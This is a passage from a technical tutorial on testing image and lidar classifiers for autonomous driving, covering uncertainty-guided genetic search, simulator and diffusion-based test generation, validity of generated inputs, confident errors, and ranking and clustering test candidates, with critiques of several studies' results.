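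| D | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.80 | 3 |

No image dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first *front*. B dominates E because B has a smaller change and a lower probability. Without the first front, nothing would dominate E, so E forms the second front. F forms the third front because E dominates it as well.

With a population of three, one generation goes as follows:

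1. Take the three current images as possible parents. To choose each parent, draw two images at random and take the one from the better front.
2. Produce three offspring by crossover and mutation, and score them on both goals.
3. Put parents and offspring together, which gives six images, and sort them into fronts.
4. Fill the next generation from the first front, then the second and so on, until a front no longer fits.
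5. Choose among the images of that front by *crowding distance*, preferring the ones in emptier regions.

In the example, the first front has four images for three places. To find an image's crowding distance, the algorithm takes the gap between its two neighbours on each goal, divides it by the full range of that goal, and adds the results. The two end points, A and D, get an infinite distance, so the algorithm always keeps them. B lies between A and C, so its distance is 0.2/0.4 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.10. C lies between B and D, so its distance is 0.3/0.4 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.35. The algorithm therefore keeps A, C and D and drops B.

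Parents compete with their offspring, so a good image cannot disappear through bad luck in one generation. Deb and colleagues call this elitism. Earlier algorithms of this kind were commonly criticised for lacking it, for sorting slowly, and for making users choose a setting by hand to space out the solutions. Crowding distance replaces that setting.

The search produces a range of images that trade off small alterations against high uncertainty. Image A is barely altered but still gives a fairly low uncertainty score, while D is heavily altered and scores much higher. The tester can decide afterwards how much alteration is acceptable.

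### Adding noise to lidar objects

Unal and colleagues applied this kind of search to driving data. They took nine classes of lidar objects from a public Woven Planet dataset, which they reduced to a tenth of its size. Cars far outnumbered cyclists and emergency vehicles, so the team discarded some cars and added examples of the rare classes. They trained on two thirds of the objects and tested on the rest. The main network was small, with layers of 100, 200 and 100 neurons, and each dropout run switched off 9% of the neurons.

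For each training object, the search looks for the noise that minimises this cost:

cost = α / U + ‖noise‖ + β · [prediction still correct]

U is the uncertainty of the prediction on the noisy object, measured by the variance over dropout runs. ‖noise‖ is the size of the noise. The bracket is 1 if the network still gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β set how much uncertainty and wrong answers count in the search. The last term requires the true label, which is available because the search alters training objects that people have already labelled.

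Suppose both weights are 0.6. One candidate has noise of size 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the network still classifies it correctly. Its objective value is 0.6/0.05 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 12.8. Another has noise of size 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the network misclassifies it. Its objective value is 0.6/0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. Lower values are better, so the second candidate is better by 9.3, of which 9 comes from the first term. If the network had classified the second candidate correctly, its value would be 4.1, still far below the first candidate's.

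The first term therefore dominates whenever U is small. If U is the variance of a single output between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 0.25, so the first term is at least 2.4, four times what the search gains from a wrong answer. However, the paper's graph of average uncertainty shows values between about 1.45 and 1.75, which must be either sums over several outputs or some other quantity. If the search used values on that scale, the first term would be only about 0.4. Raising U from 1.45 to 1.75 would then lower that term by 0.07, while a wrong answer would gain the search 0.6, so the search would mainly look for errors and uncertainty would have little influence.

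NSGA-II is also an odd choice of algorithm, because it is meant for separate objectives and this formula has already added them together. With a single objective, sorting into fronts amounts to sorting by that objective, so the search returns one best answer instead of a range of compromises. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who introduced the original NSGA, warned that the result of such a weighted sum depends largely on the weights.

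Unal and colleagues added the noisy objects to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated this for 16 combinations of weights. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original network's 0.62 or so.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | +0.1 | −9.4 | +2.0 | +11.0 |
| α = 0.3 | +8.2 | −0.6 | +9.7 | −0.6 |
| α = 0.6 | +4.1 | −0.3 | +12.0 | +7.3 |
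| α = 0.9 | +1.5 | +8.0 | +5.9 | +7.3 |

The best combination, with both weights at 0.6, raised accuracy to 73%, but the network was only 70% accurate on pedestrians and 64% on trucks. Four of the 16 combinations made the network worse. Retraining PointNet, a network designed for lidar points, raised its accuracy from about 85% to about 96%.

The headline gain of 12 points is the best of 16 attempts, and the average gain is 4.1. The results also don't change smoothly with the weights. With α at 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the result by more than nine points, and raising it further to 0.9 adds twenty. Such jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs account for much of the variation. If so, the best result overstates what the method would achieve when repeated.

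### What a retraining test has to control for

The experiment compares each network before and after retraining. Unal and colleagues list a comparison with the state of the art among their contributions, but their results include neither a coverage-guided method nor a network retrained with random noise. The gain might therefore come from adding any kind of noise, a common way to make training data more varied, or from training for longer.

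Some of the test objects may also have been copies of training objects, because the workflow diagram appears to show rare classes being oversampled before the data was split into training and test sets. If the oversampling made copies, and a lidar scan of a deer appeared in the data three times, there is about a two-in-three chance that each set contained at least one copy. The network could then classify the test copy correctly because it had memorised the training copy. This would inflate the accuracy both before and after retraining, but probably more afterwards, since the network would have had more time to memorise.

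The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of uncertainty it targets. It describes its main focus as model uncertainty, then says in the next paragraph that it focuses on aleatoric uncertainty, and finally leaves data uncertainty for future work. Variance over dropout runs normally measures model uncertainty, so the first description fits the method best.

A sound test of whether uncertain inputs improve a network would need several controls:

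- Retrain one copy of the network for just as long without any new inputs.
- Retrain another with the same number of inputs altered by random noise of the same size.
- Do the same with inputs from a rival method, such as a coverage-guided one.
- Divide the data before oversampling, and keep all copies and altered versions of an object on the same side.
- Choose the weights on a separate validation set, so that the test set plays no part in picking the winner.
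- Repeat each retraining from several random starting points and report the spread.
- Report accuracy on ordinary and altered test inputs separately.

Random noise is the most important of these. If it alone raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.72, only one of the 11 points gained would be due to the search. Generated tests also do not always help. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) reports that, in an earlier comparison of four test generators, retraining on the generated inputs slightly raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other three.

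Unal and colleagues conclude that NSGA-II takes a long time to produce uncertain examples and that a loss-based method performs similarly in less time. This weakens the case for genetic search when the tester is adding noise to the input and has access to the network, but the case is stronger when the tester wants to change the scene itself.

### Searching a simulator's settings

A search over simulator settings can move the camera or rearrange a scene, and each result is a view that is possible in the simulator. The images may still look artificial, so some researchers pass them through a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trained on real photographs to make images look realistic.

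Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, built such a system, called ORBIT. They tested it on a network they had developed in a project with the European Space Agency, which labels every pixel of an image of Mars as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. A car's network performs the same segmentation task on images of streets.

Each candidate in ORBIT is a position and orientation of the rover. The simulator renders the view, the GAN makes it realistic, and the network segments it. NSGA-II then minimises two objectives, one that is low for images unlike those already found and one that is meant to be low for images the network segments badly. Attaoui and Pastore give any image that is at least 70% sky an objective value of 2, which is high enough to remove it from the population.

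ORBIT also keeps an archive of the best images it finds. A new image enters the archive if it differs enough from every image already there. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour, but only if the network seems to do worse on the new image. This prevents the archive from filling with slight variations of one difficult rock.

The second cost is where uncertainty comes in. An earlier system, DESIGNATE, which Attaoui and Pastore developed with Lionel Briand, compares the network's output with the correct segmentation from the simulator. Many simulators cannot supply one, so ORBIT offers four substitutes that need no labels:

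- *Flip consistency* mirrors the image left to right and checks whether the network's output is mirrored too.
- *Noise consistency* adds random noise to the image and checks whether the output stays the same.
- *Surprise adequacy* compares the network's neuron activations with those on the training data.
- *Dropout variance* measures how much each pixel's output varies over five dropout runs, then averages over the image.

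Attaoui and Pastore ran each version ten times, with a population of 12 and 100 generations. They measured the network's performance on the resulting images by *mean intersection over union*. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct segmentation assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. If the network finds 80 pixels of a rock, misses 10 and wrongly adds 10, the value for rock is 80/100 = 0.80. A lower mean indicates that the search found worse failures.

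The middle two columns of the table describe the images each search found. The last two describe the network's performance on real Mars images after retraining, and the 5th percentile shows how it did on the hardest ones.

| Search goal | Median overlap on found images | First quartile | Median after retraining | 5th percentile after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip consistency | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
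| Noise consistency | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Dropout variance | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| True error (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Random settings | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| No new images, extra training | – | – | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Original network | – | – | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Dropout variance was barely better than choosing the rover's position at random. A dropout image had higher overlap than a random image 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The first quartile of overlap was higher for the dropout images, so dropout variance found fewer severe failures than random choice. Flip consistency, by contrast, matched or slightly beat the search that used the true error.

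Attaoui and Pastore suggest that the difference arises because a network that segments an image and its mirror image differently must be wrong on at least one of them, whereas a high dropout variance does not guarantee an error. Dropout variance may also have done worse because they computed it from only five runs and averaged it over the whole image. But flip consistency required extra training, because the network had not learned to handle mirrored images. They first had to train a version of it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the training data, with half of the data mirrored.

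A more basic problem with the dropout result is that the search may have run in the wrong direction. ORBIT minimises its costs, and the printed formula for the dropout cost is the average variance, so minimising it would lead to the images on which the network is *most* sure. Elsewhere, however, Attaoui and Pastore treat a lower dropout cost as better and associate it with greater uncertainty. That would make sense if their program inverted the variance, for example by computing 1/(1 + variance). The reported median costs, 0.59 and 0.51, are too large to be variances of probabilities, so the program probably used either a different formula or a different kind of output, but we cannot tell from them which direction it searched in. The printed formula for surprise adequacy raises the same question.

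The paper does not make clear whether the program maximised or minimised the dropout variance. Its replication package might, so anyone who wants to cite the result against uncertainty-guided search should check the code first. The result is direct evidence that dropout variance can be a poor search goal if the program maximised the variance, but it provides little evidence about uncertainty-guided search if the program minimised it.

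The retraining results are easier to interpret because the experiment includes several controls that the lidar study lacks. The median overlap rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with three of the ORBIT goals, but extra training without new images raised it to 0.47, so half the gain did not come from the search. Random images raised it to 0.49, the same as dropout variance. The searches helped more on the hardest images. Their 5th percentiles were around 0.20, compared with 0.17 for extra training alone and 0.11 for random images.

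Retraining also made some results worse. Before it, a quarter of the real test images had an overlap above 0.77. Afterwards, that threshold fell to between 0.63 and 0.69, depending on the method. The retrained networks did somewhat worse on easy terrain but had fewer severe failures on hard terrain. That may be a good trade-off for a vehicle, but an average alone would not show it.

ORBIT also produced much more varied images than random choice. The median distance between an image and its nearest neighbour was about 13 for every search goal and 5.9 for random images. Much of this difference comes from the archive rule, which required a distance of at least 12, so it is not evidence that any of the four goals leads to variety.

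In these first comparisons, the GAN used the simulator's correct segmentation, although ORBIT is meant to work without it. Attaoui and Pastore therefore repeated the experiments with a GAN that converts the rendered image directly. Retraining worked about as well, with medians of 0.50 or 0.51. But this kind of GAN can leave out a small rock that the simulator drew, so the tester cannot rely on the simulator's labels, and a person has to label the images before retraining.

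### What diffusion models change

A *diffusion model* produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It can follow a written description, and it usually produces more detailed and varied images than a GAN. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies of generative models in this field and listed high computing requirements among the common problems. The generators below differ mainly in how they deal with those requirements, and none of them maximises an uncertainty score.

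*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates new test images from existing street scenes without optimising anything. A captioning model describes a scene, and a language model identifies details that can change without affecting the correct answer, such as the weather or the colour of a car. The language model then rewrites the caption, for example by turning a grey car in fog into a white car in snow. A diffusion model generates the new scene while following the outlines of the old one, so that the original segmentation still applies. The network under test plays no part until the images are finished, and DILLEMA stops after step 2 of the search loop.

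Baresi and colleagues found large weaknesses in a segmentation network even without a search, by testing it on 10,000 altered images from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. The share of pixels that the network labelled correctly fell from 99% to 90% for roads, from 97% to 87% for vehicles, from 97% to 38% for pavements and from 72% to 38% for pedestrians. The image generator may have caused some of the fall for pedestrians, because two of the 13 altered images on which human judges agreed no longer showed the pedestrians properly.

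Retraining on such images raised the pedestrian figure from 38% to 62%. The mean overlap rose from 72% to 80% on the altered images and from 85% to 89% on the original ones. As in the lidar study, the alterations were not compared with simpler ones, such as changes in brightness. The overlap figures seem to give more weight to large classes, because a plain average over classes could not have reached 72% on the altered images. The overlap for a class cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, and on those images that share averaged only about 35% over the 23 classes.

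Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, optimise the image towards a chosen mistake rather than high uncertainty. Their method, HyNeA, generates a street scene, then attaches an auxiliary network that modifies the diffusion model's internal calculations. It adjusts this auxiliary network separately for each image by gradient descent, passing gradients back from the output of the network under test through every denoising step. The loss is the pixel distance from the originally generated image plus the *cross-entropy* with the chosen wrong class, which for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability of that class.

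With this goal, HyNeA favours confident mistakes. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69, and at 0.95 it is only 0.05. An uncertainty search would prefer the image at 0.5, so HyNeA can in principle find errors that an uncertainty ranking would put last. But its search stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so many of its images may lie only just past the decision boundary.

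Weissl and colleagues used HyNeA on street scenes to test YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They generated 50 images and looked at the detector's five most confident detections in each. HyNeA changed all of these detections, while GIFTbench, a competing method that runs a genetic search on a diffusion model's internal representation, changed 72%. HyNeA needed about six runs of the detector per image and GIFTbench about 232. The difference in time was much smaller, 113 seconds for HyNeA and 175 for GIFTbench, because calculating gradients through a diffusion model is slow.

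These percentages count changes from the detector's first output, without checking either output against a label. If the generator removed a car from the image and the detector no longer detected it, that would count as a success. The researchers asked people to check only HyNeA's images of everyday objects and animals, and they judged that 79% of those still showed the original class.

Another method in the study, Mimicry, comes closer to an uncertainty search. It uses a GAN to blend the internal representation of one image with that of an image from the network's second most likely class, looking for the point where the network switches between the two classes, which is also where the margin score is highest. Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's original goals with their own for the comparison, so the results do not show how well it works with its original goals. They also had no suitable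 version of it for street scenes.

Label-free goals could play a larger role when diffusion models generate the test scenes. Attaoui and Pastore point out that a diffusion model cannot produce both a landscape and a matching segmentation map, so a tester who generates scenes from scratch has no correct segmentation to guide the search. DILLEMA avoids this problem by keeping the original layout, so it can only produce variations on existing scenes. A tester who wants new layouts could instead guide the generator with flip consistency or an uncertainty score. HyNeA's loss is a sum of separate terms, so replacing the cross-entropy term with an uncertainty score should be a small change, although each dropout run would add to the already considerable computing time.

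## Screening out bad inputs and finding the errors uncertainty misses

A search that maximises uncertainty is not limited to images a person can label, so some of its results will be useless as tests. Ranking inputs by uncertainty also puts the network's confident mistakes last. Fixing the first problem can make the second worse, because many automatic filters reject unfamiliar images along with meaningless ones.

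### Why the search drifts towards images nobody can label

The search in the previous section altered a bicycle photo until the classifier gave bicycle 0.48 and pedestrian 0.47. If the other seven classes share the remaining 0.05 equally, the entropy is about 0.95, less than half the nine-class maximum of ln 9, or 2.20. To reach the maximum, a search has to make all nine classes equally likely. It can do this by removing the features of every class, for instance with darkness or noise, or by mixing features of many classes. A person will probably struggle to label either result. A search that uses the margin score drifts less towards such images, because the score reaches its maximum as soon as the top two classes tie.

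Tightly limiting how much each pixel can change keeps the bicycle recognisable, but the search may then find a faint noise pattern that no camera would produce. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, consider such images more relevant to security testing than to ordinary functional testing.

An image may be useless because more than one label could be right or because no label is. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call the first kind *ambiguous* and the second *invalid*. Other images are clear but of a kind that was rare in the training data, like the horse-drawn carriage. They looked for ambiguous images among the 300 handwritten digits with the highest entropy in a test set of 10,000 and found only 18. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and some were clear digits that the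 network was unsure about anyway. A tester wants the clear ones, but the entropy score does not separate them from the rest.

Weiss and colleagues also measured how well different scores separate ambiguous and invalid images from ordinary ones. The invalid images were pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier and digits given to a clothing classifier. The table shows AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

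| Score | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: invalid | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mutual information over dropout runs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Surprise adequacy (Mahalanobis version) | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Softmax entropy mostly picks out ambiguous images, while surprise adequacy picks out invalid ones and gives ambiguous images *lower* surprise scores than ordinary ones. A tester could therefore combine them, treating high entropy with low surprise as a sign of an ambiguous image and high surprise as a sign of an invalid or unfamiliar one. The two kinds of image are probably harder to separate in practice, because Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training data, whereas a driving network may not have been trained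 on images like a figure behind a raindrop.

### How often generated tests are invalid

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured the problem of invalid test images with an automatic validator. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the network under test. An autoencoder reconstructs images better when they resemble its training data, so they counted an image as invalid if its reconstruction was poor. They set the cut-off using unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier.

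One study tested three generators on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. A validator that screens out invalid images rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, and between 73% and 100% in the worst cases. It rejected every test from the generator DeepConcolic. All three generators were designed to increase neuron coverage, which did not prevent them from producing invalid images. In 72% of comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones.

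Riccio and Tonella then asked people. They defined a valid input as one to which a person can confidently give a label from the task. They hired 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing platform and had two of them judge each image. The images came from five generators:

- DeepXplore changes pixels by adding light, patches or black squares.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal representation of a generative model.
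- DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves and bends them.

The table shows the percentage of images that the validator from Dola and colleagues accepted, the percentage that people recognised as belonging to the task, and the percentage of recognised images that still showed the original digit.

| Generator | Digits: validator | Digits: people | Digits: label kept | House numbers: validator | House numbers: people | House numbers: label kept |
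|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35 | 81 | 92 | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 37 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 90 | 99 | 54 | 99 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 93 | 0 | 61 | 9 |

The validator did especially badly on DeepXplore's digits. The assessors agreed on 93 of these, recognising 75 and rejecting 18. The validator rejected 65 of the 75 they recognised and accepted all 18 they rejected. DeepXplore often changes the black background, which was the same in every training image. That made the images unlike the training data, but people could still read the digits. The 42% from the earlier study therefore measures how many tests differed from the training data, and probably overstates how many were unreadable.

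The validator can also accept invalid images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it accepted every image from Sinvad, but people recognised only 60% of the images they agreed on. The rest combined plausible textures into objects that do not exist.

A more serious drawback for driving is that validators of this kind may reject valid images of unfamiliar objects. For example, an autoencoder trained on roads without horse-drawn carriages may badly reconstruct a clear photo of one. A filter that removes everything unlike the training data could therefore discard the images the team would learn most from.

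The last column matters even when every image is readable. Generators usually keep an image's old label after altering it, and report an error when the network's answer differs from that label. But if the alteration turns a 5 into a convincing 6 and the network classifies it as a 6, the reported error is false. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. At that rate, if the roadside team's generator reported errors on 200 readable images, only 76 would be real mistakes.

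These percentages come from a narrow set of images, since every digit started as a 5 and every ImageNet image started as a photo of a pizza. Riccio and Tonella also left out images on which the two assessors disagreed, including about a quarter of the house-number images. Many of those were probably hard to read, so the true share of usable images may be lower.

### Later ways of keeping tests valid

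Dola and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to build validity into the search. Their version of DeepXplore maximises

original goal + λ · estimated density of the image

where the density comes from the autoencoder and λ sets how much it counts. With the same seeds, the new search produced 5.6 times as many valid digits as the old one and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the autoencoder that guided the search also judged its results, so the experiment does not show how many of the extra images people could label.

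*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) used human judges to test a similar idea, keeping a generative model closer to its typical outputs. The judges accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) without this restriction and 80% at the best setting. The best setting differed between datasets, so a tester would have to tune it for each one.

Diffusion models can preserve labels much better, but a high overall validity rate can hide a lower rate among the failures. For DILLEMA, the system that rewrites captions, Baresi and colleagues had people check 300 randomly chosen images from a classification task, and only one had lost its label. Among the images that the classifier got wrong, people judged only 82.7% valid. An invalid image is more likely than a valid one to cause an apparent error, so invalid images are overrepresented among the reported failures. The same could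 happen at the top of an uncertainty ranking. If 1% of 10,000 generated candidates were invalid and all of them scored highly, they would take up half of a budget of 200 labels. A tester should therefore measure validity on the selected images, not on a random sample of the generator's output.

Researchers have also changed what they ask the judges. Weissl and colleagues let them answer that they were unsure, and reported the share of such answers as a measure of ambiguity. They also had people rate realism from 0 to 1, because a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if the object is identifiable. Riccio and Tonella treat realism as a separate property. For a driving network, it makes sense to ask about both the label and realism, since a cartoon cyclist is easy to label but looks little like what the camera will see.

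Results on digits may not carry over to road scenes. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators on digits, small photographs and ImageNet. They could not get Sinvad's original generative model to work on ImageNet.

Human checking can be selective too. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) trained a validator that combines several measures of how two images differ. They used *active learning*, in which people judge a few images at a time and the program selects which images they judge next. Their validator was at least 12.9% more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with, and active learning contributed a 7.5% improvement. An approach like this could learn that snow is acceptable, unlike a validator trained only on dry streets.

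### How a network can be confidently wrong

For a classifier with two classes, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the difference between the two raw scores. The last layer computes s as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers have extracted, usually plus a constant. If an unusual image doubles the strength of every feature, s roughly doubles too. At s = 2 the probability is 0.88, at s = 4 it is 0.98, and at s = 8 it is 0.9997. Nothing in the formula depends on how many training images had similar features. A horse-drawn carriage with a large body and big wheels might produce strong truck features, and the network would then confidently call it a truck.

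*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* illustrates this with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. A score based on competition between the classes is high along the border between the crescents and low far from it, even where there is no training data. It therefore misses errors on points well outside both crescents.

Repeating the run with dropout catches some of these errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues sorted images into four patterns, according to whether each of two measures from the section on choosing a score was high or low: the margin between the top two classes, and the share of dropout runs whose prediction differs from the ordinary one. They counted a margin as high above 0.7 and low below 0.3, and the share of differing runs as high above 0.6 and low below 0.4.

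| Margin | Dropout disagreement | How common in existing data | Errors with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Typical of adversarial images | Both measures flag them |
| High | High | Uncommon | Only dropout flags them |
| Low | Low | Uncommon | Only the margin flags them |
| High | Low | Typical of correctly classified images | Neither measure flags them |

On one network that classifies small photographs, correctly classified images had an average margin of 0.945 and an average disagreement of 0.072. For images from one adversarial attack, the averages were 0.016 and 0.869. Most test collections contain mainly these two patterns, so an uncertainty score can look excellent on them and still miss confident errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues call the other patterns uncommon because existing tools rarely find them, but images with those patterns could be widespread in the real world.

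The KuK tool searches for confident, stable errors in three stages. It first lowers the margin until the classifier gets some images in the population wrong. It then raises the margin while prioritising images that are still misclassified. Once the margin is high enough, it reduces the disagreement between dropout runs. For the roadside bicycle, that would mean altering the image past the point where bicycle and pedestrian tie, until the classifier gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

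To find a confident error, the search must first raise the uncertainty score and then lower it in later stages. Those later stages need the correct label, because a search that simply lowered uncertainty would return easy images that the network classifies correctly. KuK takes the label from the original image, so it is crucial that changes to the image preserve that label. As the classifier becomes more confident that a bicycle is a pedestrian, a person should check more carefully that the image still looks like a bicycle.

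### Adding a score for unusual inputs

Ranking existing images requires a score that works without labels. DuFP, the method introduced in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, looks for both uncertain and unusual images by comparing each candidate with the training data. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features that enter the last layer, scaled so that every feature vector has length 1. Group them by true class.
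2. Do the same for a candidate. For each class c, find the distance r_c from the candidate to its k-th nearest training image in that class, where k is a fixed fraction of the size of the class.
3. Estimate how densely the training images of each class surround the candidate. With d features, the density is proportional to 1/r_cᵈ.
4. Compute the *ambiguity score*, which is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the class the network predicted. Each probability is proportional to the density times the class's share of the training data.
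5. Compute the *atypicality score*, which is one divided by the density of the predicted class.
6. Take the logarithm of each score, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 over all the candidates, and combine them as (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality.

This example assumes classes of equal size, three candidates, and a λ of 0.2, the usual setting. The table shows each candidate's distance to the predicted class and to the nearest other class.

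| Candidate | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist who resembles a pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Carriage that the network calls a truck | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary truck | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The carriage is clearly closer to the trucks than to any other class, so its ambiguity score is lower than the cyclist's. But it is far from every truck in the training data, so the atypicality score moves it to the top of the ranking. The number of features does not affect the result here, because it multiplies all the logarithms equally and the rescaling cancels it.

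The experiments used four image datasets and two text datasets. Each had an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version, for a total of 18 cases. The corruptions included noise, blur and weather effects. The researchers compared DuFP with 23 other methods, 22 of them in the ranking experiment. DuFP gave the best ranking in 14 cases and the second best in the other four.

They scored the rankings by *average percentage of fault detection* (APFD), which depends on the average position of the errors in the ranking. A random order scores about 50. In the roadside example, with 500 errors among 10,000 images, a perfect order would score 97.5. The next table shows the published results averaged over the six datasets.

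| Ranking method | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 87.7 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Softmax entropy | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Neuron coverage, highest individual coverage first | 48.9 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Neuron coverage, most new coverage first | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

The other three softmax scores (margin, maximum probability and Gini) were within 0.2 of entropy in every column. Both coverage rankings were close to chance on average, but the first varied widely, scoring 69.4 on adversarial house numbers, better than DuFP's 65.8, but 28.1 on one text dataset, far worse than a random order. Surprise adequacy, which the researchers turned into a coverage measure, also did little better than chance.

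DuFP's advantage over softmax was largest on adversarial images. On adversarial images of house numbers, for instance, it scored 65.8 while entropy scored 50.3. On corrupted images, which are closer to bad-weather driving conditions, it beat the best softmax score by only 0.3 to 2.2 points. A team testing for fog and rain can therefore expect a small gain.

The gain might be larger for unfamiliar objects such as carriages, but the experiments did not test this, because every input belonged to a class the network had learned. DuFP could also fail on such objects, because networks sometimes give an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one, as Weiss and colleagues note. If a carriage's features matched those of ordinary trucks, its atypicality score would be low as well.

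Ranking unusual images higher also has a drawback. Random noise and broken renderings are unusual too, so the atypicality score should raise them along with the carriage. The benchmark did not include such images as a separate group, so it does not measure how often they would displace useful tests.

The best weight for atypicality, λ, depends on the data. Ambiguity contributed most of the benefit, and an intermediate λ usually worked best. But on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and fewer training images per class, the researchers had to reduce λ from 0.2 to 0.01. The roadside team could choose its own value using the labelled images it keeps for checking uncertainty scores.

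DuFP needs the training data and access to the network's features, but little computing time. It ranked 10,000 small photographs in about 11 seconds and took just under five minutes on ImageNet-100. It does not work directly for steering angles, because both scores require a predicted class. A tester could still measure how far a frame's features are from those of the nearest training frames and combine that distance with the variance of the predicted angle.

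### When 200 uncertain images show one problem

Suppose the roadside team's test car waits at a junction for 20 seconds with a half-hidden cyclist in view, and its camera saves ten frames a second, producing 200 nearly identical images. If the cyclist confuses the network, all 200 could reach the top of the ranking and use up the whole labelling budget. The team might then report 200 errors that all involve the same cyclist.

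A tester can avoid most of the waste before labelling by going down the ranking and accepting an image only if it differs enough from every image already accepted. ORBIT's archive applies a similar rule to generated images. If the junction frames are all within 0.1 of each other and the minimum distance is 0.3, the team labels only one of them.

Clustering is the main alternative. The tester groups the candidates by their features and takes the few most uncertain from each group. Taking two or three is safer than taking one, since the network may happen to be right about the first. Both methods select some lower-ranked candidates, so they will often find fewer errors in total but more separate causes. *DeepGD*, which searches for a set of images that is both uncertain and varied, found more faults for the same number of labels than nine other selection methods across six pairings of dataset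 and network. *DeepGD* acknowledges that the field needs other ways to estimate how many distinct faults a network has. A study that counts faults by clustering features may favour a method that spreads its choices over those same features.

Clustering also works for steering networks, because it does not need class probabilities. In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) grouped inputs using only the inputs themselves. Their datasets included driving images with steering angles. To choose among the many ways to compress and cluster images, they trained a separate network to tell the clusters apart and kept the grouping on which it did best. They then planted artificial faults in the networks under test and looked for clusters that exposed them. They could expose the faults every time with 9% of the inputs, compared with a 65% probability for a random 9%.

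De Vita and colleagues combined clusters according to the faults they exposed, which a tester would not know in advance. This is good evidence that failures concentrate in a few kinds of input, but weaker evidence that a tester could pick the right clusters before labelling any images. A practical compromise is to label a few images from each cluster, then focus the remaining labelling on the clusters where errors appear.

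The choice of features matters for both methods. If the network under test represents carriages and trucks similarly, clustering its features will group the two together, and the team may label only trucks. Features from a separate network trained on a wide range of images are less likely to share that weakness.

### A screening order

For the roadside team, with 200 labels to spend, a sensible order would be:

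1. **Remove obvious failures automatically.** Delete blank or corrupted files, and generated images that exceed the agreed limit on changes. Don't delete an image only because it is unlike the training data.
2. **Score what remains for both uncertainty and unusualness.** Choose the weight between them on labelled images that include known errors.
3. **Go down the ranking with a minimum distance.** Collect about 300 images, to allow for some that people will reject.
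4. **Have two people look at each image without seeing the network's answer or the seed's label.** Let them reply that they cannot tell, or that the object belongs to none of the nine classes. For generated images, also ask whether a camera on a car could have taken the picture.
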